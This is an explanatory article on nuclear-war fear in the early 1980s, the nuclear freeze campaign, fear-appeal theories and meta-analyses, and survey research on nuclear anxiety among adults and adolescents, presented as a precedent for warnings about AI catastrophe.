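# Nuclear War Warnings and the 1980s Freeze Campaign as a Precedent for AI Risk Messages

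## Nuclear fear in the early 1980s and the theory of fear appeals

The nuclear freeze campaign was a political movement in the United States in the early 1980s that called for a mutual, verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union. Millions of people feared a nuclear war, and the campaign gave them a demand to make of their governments. The campaign is relevant to present-day warnings of AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, because those warnings also describe a danger that a private citizen cannot remove alone. How relevant it is depends on when fear leads people to act and when it leads them to avoid thinking about the danger. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s through experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that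 describe a danger in order to persuade people to take a recommended action.

### The danger and the people who could reduce it

Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads produced since 1945. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). By the early 1980s it had shrunk, and the Soviet stockpile had overtaken it and was still growing. Each country then held more than 20,000 warheads.

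Arms control had meanwhile stalled. In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that capped the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was also fielding new missiles within range of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles there from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. That October he told a group of newspaper editors that he could imagine an exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons that didn't lead either superpower to push the button. Members of his administration spoke publicly about how the country might fight and recover from a nuclear war.

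A household could do little about any of this. It could store food, dig a shelter or move away from likely targets, and the federal government had civil defense plans along those lines, but none of these steps made war less likely. Governments made the decisions that affected the likelihood of war, such as how many warheads to build, where to put missiles and whether to ratify a treaty. Two of those governments held nearly all the weapons, so an agreement between them could cover nearly all of the danger. A frightened citizen who wanted to reduce that danger had to work through people in office.

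### From dental hygiene to danger control

In the best-known early experiment on fear appeals, reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) gave high school students one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three had the same information about tooth decay and the same advice on caring for teeth, but they differed in how strongly they appealed to fear. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) cites the experiment as a case in which people followed the advice more when the message appealed less strongly to fear. It also cites experiments with the opposite result.

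Janis and Feshbach explained their finding by how people defend themselves against anxiety. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes their account as saying that an anxious listener may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. Janis and others later developed this into a curvilinear theory, in which some fear motivates people but too much drives them away.

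Rogers (1975) shifted attention from the amount of fear to the beliefs that a message produces. His protection motivation theory has three components: how bad the event would be (he wrote of its "noxiousness"), how probable it is, and how well the recommended response protects against it. The last of these is response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action, if carried out, reduces the danger. Rogers at first expected people to combine the components by multiplication:

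*protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy*

Under this rule, a person who rates any one component at zero has no motivation to act, however high the other two are. Nuclear war, for example, could hardly be more severe, but the rule implies that someone who thought no action would make any difference would still do nothing.

The formula had no place for a person's doubts about their own ability. A smoker may accept that quitting prevents cancer and still believe that he cannot quit. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, therefore added self-efficacy, the belief that one is able to carry out the recommended action. They had 153 undergraduate smokers read made-up educational essays that varied in four respects: the probability of illness from smoking, its seriousness, the effectiveness of quitting, and the reader's capacity to control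 the habit. In the revised theory of 1983, people make two appraisals, and each has a credit and a debit side:

*threat appraisal = (severity + vulnerability) − rewards of carrying on as before*

*coping appraisal = (response efficacy + self-efficacy) − costs of the response*

Vulnerability here is the probability that the harm will reach oneself. Protection motivation is highest when both appraisals are high. The plus signs are a change from the earlier version, which Rogers tested in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (1985). He gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger and asked whether they intended to take the recommended precaution. Their answers fitted addition much better than multiplication. If people do add, a weak belief in the remedy lowers the intention to act without eliminating it, and a very severe threat can partly make up for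 that weak belief. However, a student experiment about a hypothetical danger provides little basis for conclusions about nuclear war.

Rogers's formulas describe how motivated a person is to take protection. They have less to offer on what frightened people do when they take none. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, took up that problem. In her extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, built on earlier work by Howard Leventhal, a person who meets a frightening message goes through two steps:

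1. The person judges the threat, that is, how severe it is and how likely it is to strike them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they feel little fear and pay no further attention.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, asking whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out.

When efficacy seems high, people turn to what Witte calls danger control, in which they think about the threat and take steps to reduce it. When efficacy seems low, they turn to fear control. They see no way to remove the cause of their fear, so they try to reduce the fear itself by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who keeps texting and decides that he can do it safely, which reduces his fear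 but not his risk of a crash.

Witte's theory implies that when people doubt the remedy, a more vivid account of the danger will make them avoid the subject more, because they have more fear to control. If Witte is right, a talk about burns and radiation that ends without proposing a credible action would leave some of its audience less willing to think about nuclear weapons than before. These people are hard to distinguish from people who never worried, because neither group does anything. Telling them apart requires asking how serious and how likely they think the danger is.

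### What the experiments show

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. The usual measure is *d*, the difference, in standard deviations, between the average result in the group that received the frightening message and the average in a group that received a milder message or none. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found an average *d* of 0.29 for attitudes, intentions and behavior together. This puts the average person who received a fear appeal at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The average *d* was 0.43 for messages that included a statement that the recommended action was feasible or effective, and 0.21 for messages without one.

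These figures support a mild version of Witte's prediction and count against a strong one. Fear appeals with efficacy statements had larger effects, but those without them still moved people in the intended direction on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also did not find the downturn at high levels of fear that Janis had expected. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Fear beyond a moderate level seems to add nothing, though the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

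There are two reasons not to read this as a refutation of Witte. First, people who received no efficacy statement did not necessarily have low efficacy. A message about tetanus may omit that vaccines work because everyone knows it, and Witte herself expected people to rely on experience and prior beliefs when a message doesn't address efficacy. In 1982, few people had any experience of preventing a nuclear war to rely on. Second, the averages measure whether people accepted the advice, while fear control concerns how people handle their feelings when they do not accept it. Only 71 of the 248 samples measured fear.

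Results from experiments that vary threat and efficacy separately are closer to the prediction, but few such experiments exist. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only studies that fully crossed the two factors and measured actual behavior, and found six. In these studies, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). An earlier, broader synthesis, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), found the most behavior change when strong fear appeals were paired with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensive responses when they were paired with low-efficacy ones.

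Results vary widely between single experiments. In the database that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled, a 2000 experiment by Smalec and Klingle on bulimia has an effect of −0.60 with a low-efficacy message and 1.40 with a high-efficacy one, the reversal that Witte predicts. In a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux on exercise, by contrast, the fear appeal worked best, at 1.42, with no efficacy message, and had no effect when the message assured women only that they were capable of exercising. The Smalec and Klingle comparisons had 22 participants each and those of Wurtele and Maddux had 40, so neither experiment is strong evidence.

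Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separately coded information about response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether people are able to do it) across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals that told people that the action worked had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not mention whether it worked. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference (0.29 with such information, 0.31 without). In a smaller set of 19 comparisons from experiments that manipulated efficacy directly, messages with both kinds of information did about as well as messages with response efficacy alone.

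Bigsby and Albarracín advise designers of fear appeals to include evidence that the response works, and the data support that advice. Reassuring people that they can carry out the response appeared not to help, but this finding is less certain. Two thirds of the comparisons contained no self-efficacy information, and among the 84 manuscripts only the one by Wurtele and Maddux varied it independently of response efficacy. Most participants were also young adults facing fairly easy tasks, such as using a condom or getting an injection, so they may have had little doubt about their ability in the first place.

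The greater difficulty is applying any of these numbers to nuclear war. About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín coded were about health. In their 11 comparisons on the environment or society, the closest category to a public danger, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues got 0.24 for a similar category, with an interval that reached almost to zero. Their database also includes a 1965 experiment by Powell, who directed the threat at the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The family version moved attitudes strongly, the personal version moved them the wrong way, and the national version had an effect of 0.01. Each version had fewer than 30 participants, so the experiment does little more than suggest that people may respond differently to a danger they share with a whole country.

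Fear appeals also change intentions more easily than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), so a campaign should find it easier to get people to sign a petition than to keep them volunteering.

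### When the recommended action is political

In the health experiments, response efficacy concerns only whether the vaccine prevents the disease. People who get vaccinated protect themselves without anyone else's cooperation. A citizen who hopes to prevent a nuclear war depends on other citizens and on at least two governments. Efficacy then requires three linked beliefs: *I can act*, *our action moves governments*, and *the policy reduces the danger*.

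Internal political efficacy, the belief that citizens can understand and take part in politics, belongs with self-efficacy under *I can act*. External political efficacy, the belief that government responds to citizens, belongs under *our action moves governments*, as does collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. Response efficacy in Rogers's sense has the best experimental support of these beliefs, but it is also the hardest for a political campaign to instill because it has to cover every step from the citizen's action to the reduction in danger.

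In 1982, a woman in Ohio might consider writing to her member of Congress to ask for a vote in favor of a nuclear freeze. She needs only half an hour and a twenty-cent stamp, and a local group can give her the address. She is more likely to doubt her standing to hold an opinion than her ability to send a letter. Officials discussed nuclear weapons in terms of warhead counts, throw-weight and verification, and she may feel that a person who cannot follow that discussion has nothing useful to tell Congress. A short, plain demand makes it easier for her to believe that she can act, because she can understand and defend it without mastering the technical details.

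She also knows that her letter alone will not change a vote. To think it worth sending, she has to believe that many others will write and that the representative will take notice when they do. She may expect many letters but think that Congress will ignore them, or think that Congress would respond to enough letters but doubt that her neighbors will write. Even if she is right to believe both, a vote in the House cannot make a treaty. The president has to negotiate one, two thirds of the Senate have to approve it, and the Soviet government, which did not answer to American voters, has to agree. A treaty could fail even after both leaders had signed it, as SALT II just had.

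A student has to brush his own teeth to benefit from the advice in the dental lecture, but if the freeze succeeds, the woman in Ohio will be just as safe whether or not she wrote. Even if she is confident that the campaign will win, she can reasonably leave the work to others. The response costs in Rogers's coping appraisal therefore weigh more heavily than they would for a vaccine, and she may need another reason to write, such as a sense of duty or the company of friends who are writing too.

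Even if the United States and the Soviet Union adopted the freeze, each would still have more than 20,000 warheads. A person hearing the campaign's message has to believe that a halt would still make war less likely, perhaps because it would keep out new missiles that would leave leaders less time to decide. She also has to believe that each side could detect cheating by the other.

As an invented example of how the links combine, suppose she puts the chance that enough people will write at 0.8, the chance that the two governments will then agree at 0.1, and the resulting cut in the risk of war at one quarter. The expected cut from the whole campaign is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2 percent of the risk. Making letters so easy to write that enough people were certain to do it would raise that to 2.5 percent, while doubling the chance that governments agree would raise it to 4 percent. A campaign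 that only makes participation easier is therefore working on the link with the least room for improvement. A 2 percent cut in the risk of nuclear war would be worth a great deal, but it may not feel like control to a frightened person, and in Witte's theory perceived efficacy determines whether people turn to danger control or fear control.

The students in Rogers's 1985 experiment combined their beliefs by adding them. If citizens do the same, some will write to governments even if they have little hope of being heard, but their willingness to write does not make governments more likely to agree.

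Fear also does not determine what a letter should ask for. The woman's neighbor may be as afraid of nuclear war as she is, as able to write, and as sure that Congress reads its mail. But if he believes the new missiles in Europe will deter a Soviet attack, he will ask the same representative to vote against the freeze.

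## How many people worried about nuclear war, and how researchers measured it

In surveys from the early 1980s, between a fifth and four fifths of young people feared war, depending on the country and the question. Most American adults said they seldom worried about nuclear war, although they expected it to kill them if it came. The results vary partly because researchers asked different questions. Some asked how likely a war was, while others asked how often people thought about it or how much the thought upset them, and a person can score high on one question and low on another. All of this was usually called nuclear anxiety, which here means worry about nuclear war as recorded in surveys and interviews, not a clinical diagnosis.

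### What adults expected and how often they worried

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. In a survey that she and her colleagues ran in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average. People in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. Asked about the next ten years, the average person called nuclear war fairly unlikely.

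These answers are compatible. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live thinks there is a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in that time, spread evenly. That is a risk of about 1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a decade, which most people would call fairly unlikely. People with the same beliefs will therefore give more alarming answers when asked about their lifetime than when asked about the next decade.

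According to Gallup polls that Fiske cites, the share of adults who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. Fiske calculates that people were in effect putting their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three. She points out that a cancer diagnosis with the same odds would upset most people considerably, yet the typical adult worried about nuclear war seldom or relatively little. People did mention fear when interviewers asked directly what emotions the idea of nuclear war brought to mind. Psychologists disagreed about whether the usual calm was a form of denial or just the inattention that most people give to politics.

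Fiske concluded that for most people, most of the time, nuclear war was not emotionally central. She was less sure that surveys captured everything people felt. Women sometimes reported more anxiety than men, and college students reported more than their parents, but women and students may just have been more willing to admit worry. Clinicians had found deep fear in some of the people they interviewed, but those people were not typical of the population, and nobody had yet interviewed a representative sample in as much depth.

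### High school seniors from 1976 to 1996

The best evidence on trends comes from Monitoring the Future, a survey of American high school seniors that University of Michigan researchers have run every year since 1975. Jerald Bachman, one of the researchers, analyzed the classes of 1976 to 1982, and *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes the method and results. Each spring the team drew a probability sample of about 130 public and private schools in 48 states and surveyed between 16,662 and 18,924 students. The questionnaire listed problems facing the nation, including the chance of nuclear war, and asked students how often they worried about each.

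In 1976, 7.2 percent of the boys said they often worried about nuclear war and 19.9 percent said they never did. By 1982, 31.2 percent said they often worried and 4.6 percent said they never did. The girls' answers changed in a similar way. The share of students who agreed or mostly agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes also rose, from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. Yet most seniors in the 1982 survey also agreed or mostly agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

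The sampling was far better than in most research on nuclear anxiety, and because the survey covered many topics, students had little reason to guess that anyone was especially interested in their answers about nuclear war. But the survey asked only how often students worried, and those who worried most often may not have worried most intensely.

Figures for later classes appear in the *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics*, under the heading *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*. They include students who answered "sometimes" as well as "often", so they are higher than Bachman's figures for "often" alone.

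| Graduating class | Worried often or sometimes about nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4% |
| 1985 | 64.5% |
| 1986 | 69.1% |
| 1987 | 58.3% |
| 1989 | 52.4% |
| 1991 | 41.5% |
| 1993 | 28.8% |
| 1996 | 21.6% |

The largest drop in a single year, almost 11 points, came between the spring of 1986 and the spring of 1987. At that point the arsenals had hardly begun to shrink, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not sign their treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles until December 1987. The share had fallen to 41.5 percent by the spring of 1991, before the Soviet Union broke up. Each side still had thousands of warheads in 1996. Students seem to have responded more to relations between the two governments than to the number of warheads.

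Perceived risk stayed comparatively low after the Cold War and rose substantially again after the war in Ukraine began, according to *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* by Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026). They screened 18,505 records and found 256 articles since the end of the Cold War that reported how people respond to nuclear weapons. They concluded that researchers had become interested in the subject again, but found only some evidence that the field had moved beyond scattered, one-off studies. Such studies seldom repeat an earlier question in the same words, which makes it hard to compare worry today with worry in 1983.

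### Studies of children and adolescents

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, the psychologists Sibylle Escalona and Milton Schwebel separately surveyed children aged 10 to 18 about nuclear war. Both found that children feared it and that many expected it to happen (The Harvard Crimson, 1984). Little research followed until the late 1970s.

Between 1978 and 1980, Beardslee and another psychiatrist, John Mack, gave questionnaires to 1,143 students, most of them adolescents, in three American cities. The American Psychiatric Association published the study in a 1982 task force report. The students who took part in 1978, in the Boston area, answered open-ended questions, including what the word "nuclear" brought to mind and how the threat of nuclear war had affected them. Most students were concerned about at least some aspect of the threat and a number were afraid, but very few had taken an active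 position. The students had learned about the threat mainly from the media and school, and hardly at all from their parents.

The study has serious weaknesses as a measure of how many young Americans feared nuclear war, and Beardslee lists several of them. He and Mack did not sample systematically. Their questionnaire covered only nuclear matters, so students knew what the investigators were interested in, and their answers could not be used to rank nuclear war against other worries. The word "nuclear" is also ambiguous. One student answered with "pipes and smokestacks" and "red warning lights", which sounds more like a power station than a war.

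John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor designed a questionnaire to avoid some of these problems. In May 1983 they gave it to 913 students aged 11 to 19 in the San Jose and Los Angeles areas, mostly from lower- and middle-income families. The students first rated 20 possible worries, including nuclear war, on a four-point scale from "not worried at all" to "very worried". Direct questions about nuclear war came later, in a separate section. Nuclear war had the third-highest rating, behind a parent's death and bad grades, and 58 percent of the students said they were worried or very worried about it. It ranked second when they picked their top five worries. About half had never talked about it with their parents.

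The Finnish study, by Tytti Solantaus and colleagues, had a much larger and more systematic sample. They mailed a questionnaire to young people aged 12 to 18 as part of a survey of health habits, and 6,851 replied, a response rate of 81 percent. Before any question about war, respondents had to name their three main hopes and three main fears. War was among the fears of 81 percent, far more than any other fear. Only about a third named peace among their hopes, and work and employment were the most common hope. Solantaus suggested that peace might be an empty idea to young people, meaning little more than the absence of war.

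In 1983 Eric Chivian and colleagues, working with Soviet physicians, took a version of the California questionnaire to two Soviet summer camps. They interviewed about 50 children and collected 293 questionnaires. Nuclear war was the children's greatest worry, and almost 90 percent found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing. But they were more optimistic than American children that no such war would happen in their lifetimes. Seventy-five percent felt positive about the possibility of preventing one, compared with 25 percent of the Americans.

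Those percentages are a poor guide to Soviet children in general. One camp was for children the authorities had chosen for their schoolwork, athletics or citizenship, and the other was for the children of airport workers. Nearly all the children had also taken part in official peace education, so they may have known which answers adults approved of. Still, the Soviet children reported both more worry and more hope than the Americans, which suggests that worry and hopelessness should not be treated as the same thing.

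Evidence on children under 11 was mostly anecdotal. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, a review of the research, also notes that few studies covered young children.

### How the question changed the answer

A survey of more than a thousand students in Toronto in 1984 shows how much depends on wording, because Sommers and colleagues put several kinds of question to the same students. Beardslee reports these results:

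| What the students had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name their three greatest worries, with no list to choose from | 51% mentioned war and peace |
| Rate nine listed worries by importance | 63% called nuclear war very important |
| Say how often they thought about nuclear war | 10% every day |
| Say how often they felt fear or anxiety about it | 8% almost every day |

A newspaper could accurately have reported either that 63 percent of these teenagers were very worried about nuclear war or that 8 percent felt afraid of it almost every day. People asked to rate a listed danger can call it very important even if they haven't thought about it for weeks. An open-ended question shows what is already on their minds, but it is also biased, because a person can care about nuclear war and still mention exams and a sick grandmother first.

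The subject of an open question also affects how many people mention nuclear war. Daniel Offer and colleagues asked 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area about problems facing the world, and only about a fifth brought up nuclear issues, including nuclear energy. The Finnish researchers asked about personal fears, allowed three answers and counted any mention of war. Finnish teenagers may well have been more afraid than those in Chicago, but the gap between the Finnish 81 percent and Chicago's fifth doesn't measure how much more.

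Pollsters have often asked adults to name the most important problem facing the country. A respondent who gives only one answer may choose unemployment and leave out nuclear war, even if he fears both. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) addressed this problem in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*. An open question can still show change if researchers ask it the same way each time. In 1986, Mayton and Delamater repeated a test that Elder had given to university students in 1965. The share who mentioned nuclear war without prompting had risen from about 8 percent to about 18 percent.

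Answers to questions about likelihood depend just as much on wording. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports a survey of 10,720 New Jersey high school students. Half expected a major nuclear blast, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. An article could report any of these figures as the share of teenagers who "expect nuclear war".

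### The dispute over frightened children

Critics accused researchers and teachers of exaggerating children's fear of nuclear war or of causing it. In 1985 Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn attacked the studies in "Terrorizing Children", an article in the magazine *Commentary*. According to a later *Commentary* article, *The Scandal of Peace Education*, they argued that amateurs in survey work had produced most of the studies and that even the others combined shoddy methods with a political purpose. The later article adds that children easily pick up fear from adults, so lessons meant to relieve the fear may create it.

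*Crisis Magazine*'s *The Children Against Nukes* argues that the freeze movement was terrifying children about nuclear war. It cites a newspaper poll in which 64 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds named the US-Soviet nuclear buildup as their top concern, compared with 43 percent of adults. Twenty-four percent of the teenagers said they had dreamed about nuclear war, twice the share of adults. Freeze groups offered such figures as evidence that Reagan's nuclear policy was to blame for children's fear.

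Critics are right that the earliest studies used poor methods, and Beardslee concedes much of this. The criticism does not apply to Monitoring the Future or the Finnish survey, which used systematic samples and asked about war among many other topics. The timing is also evidence against the claim that the freeze movement created the fear. Worry among high school seniors was already rising in the late 1970s, before the campaign began, and Escalona and Schwebel had found similar fears in the early 1960s. The campaign may still have added to the fear, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of the new missiles and talk of fighting a nuclear war, which provoked the campaign and also alarmed children.

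Researchers could have found out whether lessons frightened children by comparing classes before and after a course with similar classes that did not take it. In 1986, Beardslee was still calling for systematic evaluation of the new curricula. Students in California named school among their main sources of information about nuclear war, so lessons could have influenced them, but 42 percent felt that their schools had not told them enough.

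Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist, had a different objection, which was that deep concern was largely confined to young people with upper-class parents who were active in the nuclear movement. He based this on talking with young people over several sessions each. Working-class children had other troubles, he said, and some of the young people who professed fear might have been pretending. Beardslee replied that Coles had not said how he chose the young people or how many he had interviewed. He also pointed to the 1982 survey of seniors, in which those who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. In Toronto, the students who felt fear daily came from poorer families than the rest.

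The surveys are much stronger evidence about social class than Coles's interviews. They are weaker evidence of how deep the fear went, because a student can tick "often" and think no more about it. In another interview study, whose sample was no more representative than Coles's, all 31 Boston-area teenagers said that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day, and a few had decided not to have children.

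### Nuclear worry and mental health

Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown that the threat of nuclear war caused serious mental illness in children, and that no large study had tried to find out. Researchers had instead looked for traits associated with worry about nuclear war, and their results conflict.

In several surveys, the worried students were doing rather well. The most worried Californian students scored higher on self-esteem and adjustment than their classmates, talked more with their parents about nuclear war and had more hope of preventing it. Finnish teenagers who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. Most Toronto students thought they had no influence over whether a nuclear attack happened, but those who felt fear daily were more likely than the others to believe they could influence politics.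 The students who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness.

The psychologist Michael Newcomb found nearly the opposite. According to Fiske's summary of his results, people with more nuclear anxiety had lower self-esteem, felt more vulnerable, used more drugs and felt they had less social support. Fiske adds that it is unclear whether nuclear anxiety makes people more vulnerable or whether people who are vulnerable for other reasons dwell on nuclear war.

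The conflict may have arisen because the researchers were measuring different states of mind. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* (Diamond and Bachman, 1986), an analysis of the Monitoring the Future surveys, split nuclear anxiety into two parts. As quoted in a University of Chicago thesis by Powell, it defined nuclear concern as frequent worry about the risk of nuclear war and nuclear despair as the belief that annihilation is coming. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that the two hardly correlate, and that students high in concern tended to be interested in government and to have a stronger sense of political efficacy. A scale that mixes worry with hopelessness could therefore make nuclear anxiety look healthy in one study and unhealthy in another.

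The link between worry and efficacy fits Kim Witte's theory of fear appeals, if students who felt powerless protected themselves by not thinking about the danger. But researchers surveyed the students only once. Students who follow politics may worry more because they hear more about nuclear weapons, and may also feel more comfortable with public affairs. Some students who reported no fear may never have cared about the subject.

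A Finnish study collected questionnaires from 1,518 adolescents, with an average age of almost 17, in the two months before the Gulf War began in January 1991. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) reported that those who had feared nuclear war were more likely to have common mental disorders five years later.

This is better evidence than a single survey because the fear was measured before the follow-up, but the word "increases" in the title implies causation, which an observational study can't establish. An anxious temperament could make someone worry about war at 17 and develop an anxiety disorder at 22 without the worry having caused the disorder. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only as far as researchers have measured them. Only 47 percent of the 1,493 respondents agreed to the follow-up.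 The first survey also took place during an international crisis, when even people who rarely thought about war may have been afraid.

Surveys after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 again found an association between fear of nuclear war and poorer mental health, but did not establish its cause. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that Czech university students who feared nuclear war more also had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022), based on a March 2022 survey of 3,091 German adults, found higher odds of probable depression among people with more fear of nuclear war. The odds ratio was 1.22, where 1 would mean no association. It was 1.25 for fear of conventional war, so the association is not specific to nuclear weapons. Depression can also make people expect the worst,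 so some respondents may have feared war because they were depressed.

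## Why most people who feared nuclear war did nothing about it

In the surveys that Fiske reviewed, 77 percent of Americans favored a mutual nuclear freeze, but the typical supporter did nothing else to support it. Most people did not write to Congress or a newspaper, sign a petition, or join or give money to an antinuclear group. This is partly because most people pay little attention to politics and seldom do more than vote. But people put their own chance of being killed in a nuclear war at about one in three, a risk few political issues carry, and observers disagreed about why it did not move more of them to act.

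Some psychiatrists and activists believed that people had pushed intense fear out of their minds. Others believed that people saw nothing useful to do. Many people may instead have trusted nuclear weapons to prevent a war and so had no complaint to take to Congress. The reason mattered to organizers because it affected what they should say. People who have suppressed their fear may need help feeling it, people who doubt that letters work need evidence that they do, and people who trust deterrence need an argument about missiles.

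### Psychic numbing

In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began studying the survivors of Hiroshima, the subject of his book *Death in Life*. According to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, he was struck that nobody had attempted a comprehensive study of the bombing's psychological effects in seventeen years. He used the term "psychic numbing" for a reduced capacity or inclination to feel in the face of mass death, and he came to apply it to the American public as well as to survivors. In an interview in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he said that after the invention of the hydrogen bomb people took in the fact that a war could end the world, but suppressed it. The knowledge remained but "simply became outside of awareness". He considers some nuclear fear appropriate and thinks that numbing it adds to the danger.

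In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), which he wrote with Richard Falk, Lifton described illusions that helped people stay calm. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) lists them again, including the beliefs that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited, that evacuation plans would work, that shelters would save lives, and that someone would rebuild the cities afterwards. Lifton also accused psychiatrists and other professionals of helping to make nuclear weapons seem normal. His example is a panel that the National Security Council and the Federal Civil Defense Administration set up in 1956. The panel warned that stressing annihilation would make the public want to avoid nuclear war at any cost and would weaken support for policies that risked one. It recommended calm discussion groups across the country, but few officials wanted to organize them. Lifton did not think such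 efforts had caused the numbing, which he said would have occurred without them.

Survivors of Hiroshima had lived through a nuclear attack, while Americans had only imagined one, so evidence of numbing in survivors does not show that the American public was numb. The illusions are also a doubtful explanation of inaction in the 1980s. By then most adults did not expect to survive a nuclear war, so they can't have had much faith in shelters. Lifton wrote in 1987 that most Americans had begun to lose these illusions before Reagan's plan for a missile shield gave them a new one. But the new illusion can't explain why a Pittsburgh survey found most people inactive in 1982, because Reagan did not announce the shield until March 1983.

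*Scared stiff*, a 1986 article of advice for peace activists in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, rules out two other explanations and concludes that people were numbed to the nuclear threat. It argues that they couldn't be apathetic, because polls showed they knew the threat was dire, and couldn't be paralyzed by terror, because adults reported little fear. They must therefore have been working at not caring, it says, which left them without the energy to act. But people could also have known the threat was dire, thought they couldn't change it, and got on with other things without much effort. The article quotes the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who thought the main obstacle was neither apathy nor terror but "simply a feeling of helplessness".

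### Suppressed despair

Joanna Macy, an antinuclear activist and scholar of Buddhism, gave an account close to Lifton's but put more weight on grief. She told On Being's *Joanna Macy* (2019) that organizing on nuclear power around the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident taught her that denial came more from fear of pain than from indifference or ignorance. In Spirituality & Health's *Living for the Future with Joanna Macy*, she explained that people block their grief and dread because they find these feelings frightening and take them for weakness or a private neurosis. She said in Personal Transformation's *Transforming Despair* that people also fear despair would paralyze them, because each of them is just one person.

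Macy's remedy was a group workshop, and her *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983) was the handbook for leading one. The reasoning, according to an extract on despair work at Quest for Meaning, is that repression drains people physically and mentally, so bringing the repressed feeling to the surface also releases energy. In the later workshops described in Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025), participants began with gratitude, acknowledged their suffering, looked at their situation from a new perspective, and then turned back to action. Macy wanted them to see their pain for the world as a form of compassion rather than a symptom to manage, and she did not regard the workshops as therapy.

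Goroff (1988) claims in *Transcending Despair* that people who repress their fear of nuclear disaster come to feel powerless and so do nothing. If that is right, telling them that their letters matter will achieve little until they have faced that fear.

### Low efficacy

Fiske thought most people were about as calm as they seemed. Her *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) examined the gap between the horrific war people imagined and their relative lack of emotion and action. In a longer 1986 paper, she compared the average citizen to a friend of hers with cancer, who had about a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend believed she could do nothing to change her odds. She seldom worried, did not look for support, and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and adaptable, and others said she was denying reality.

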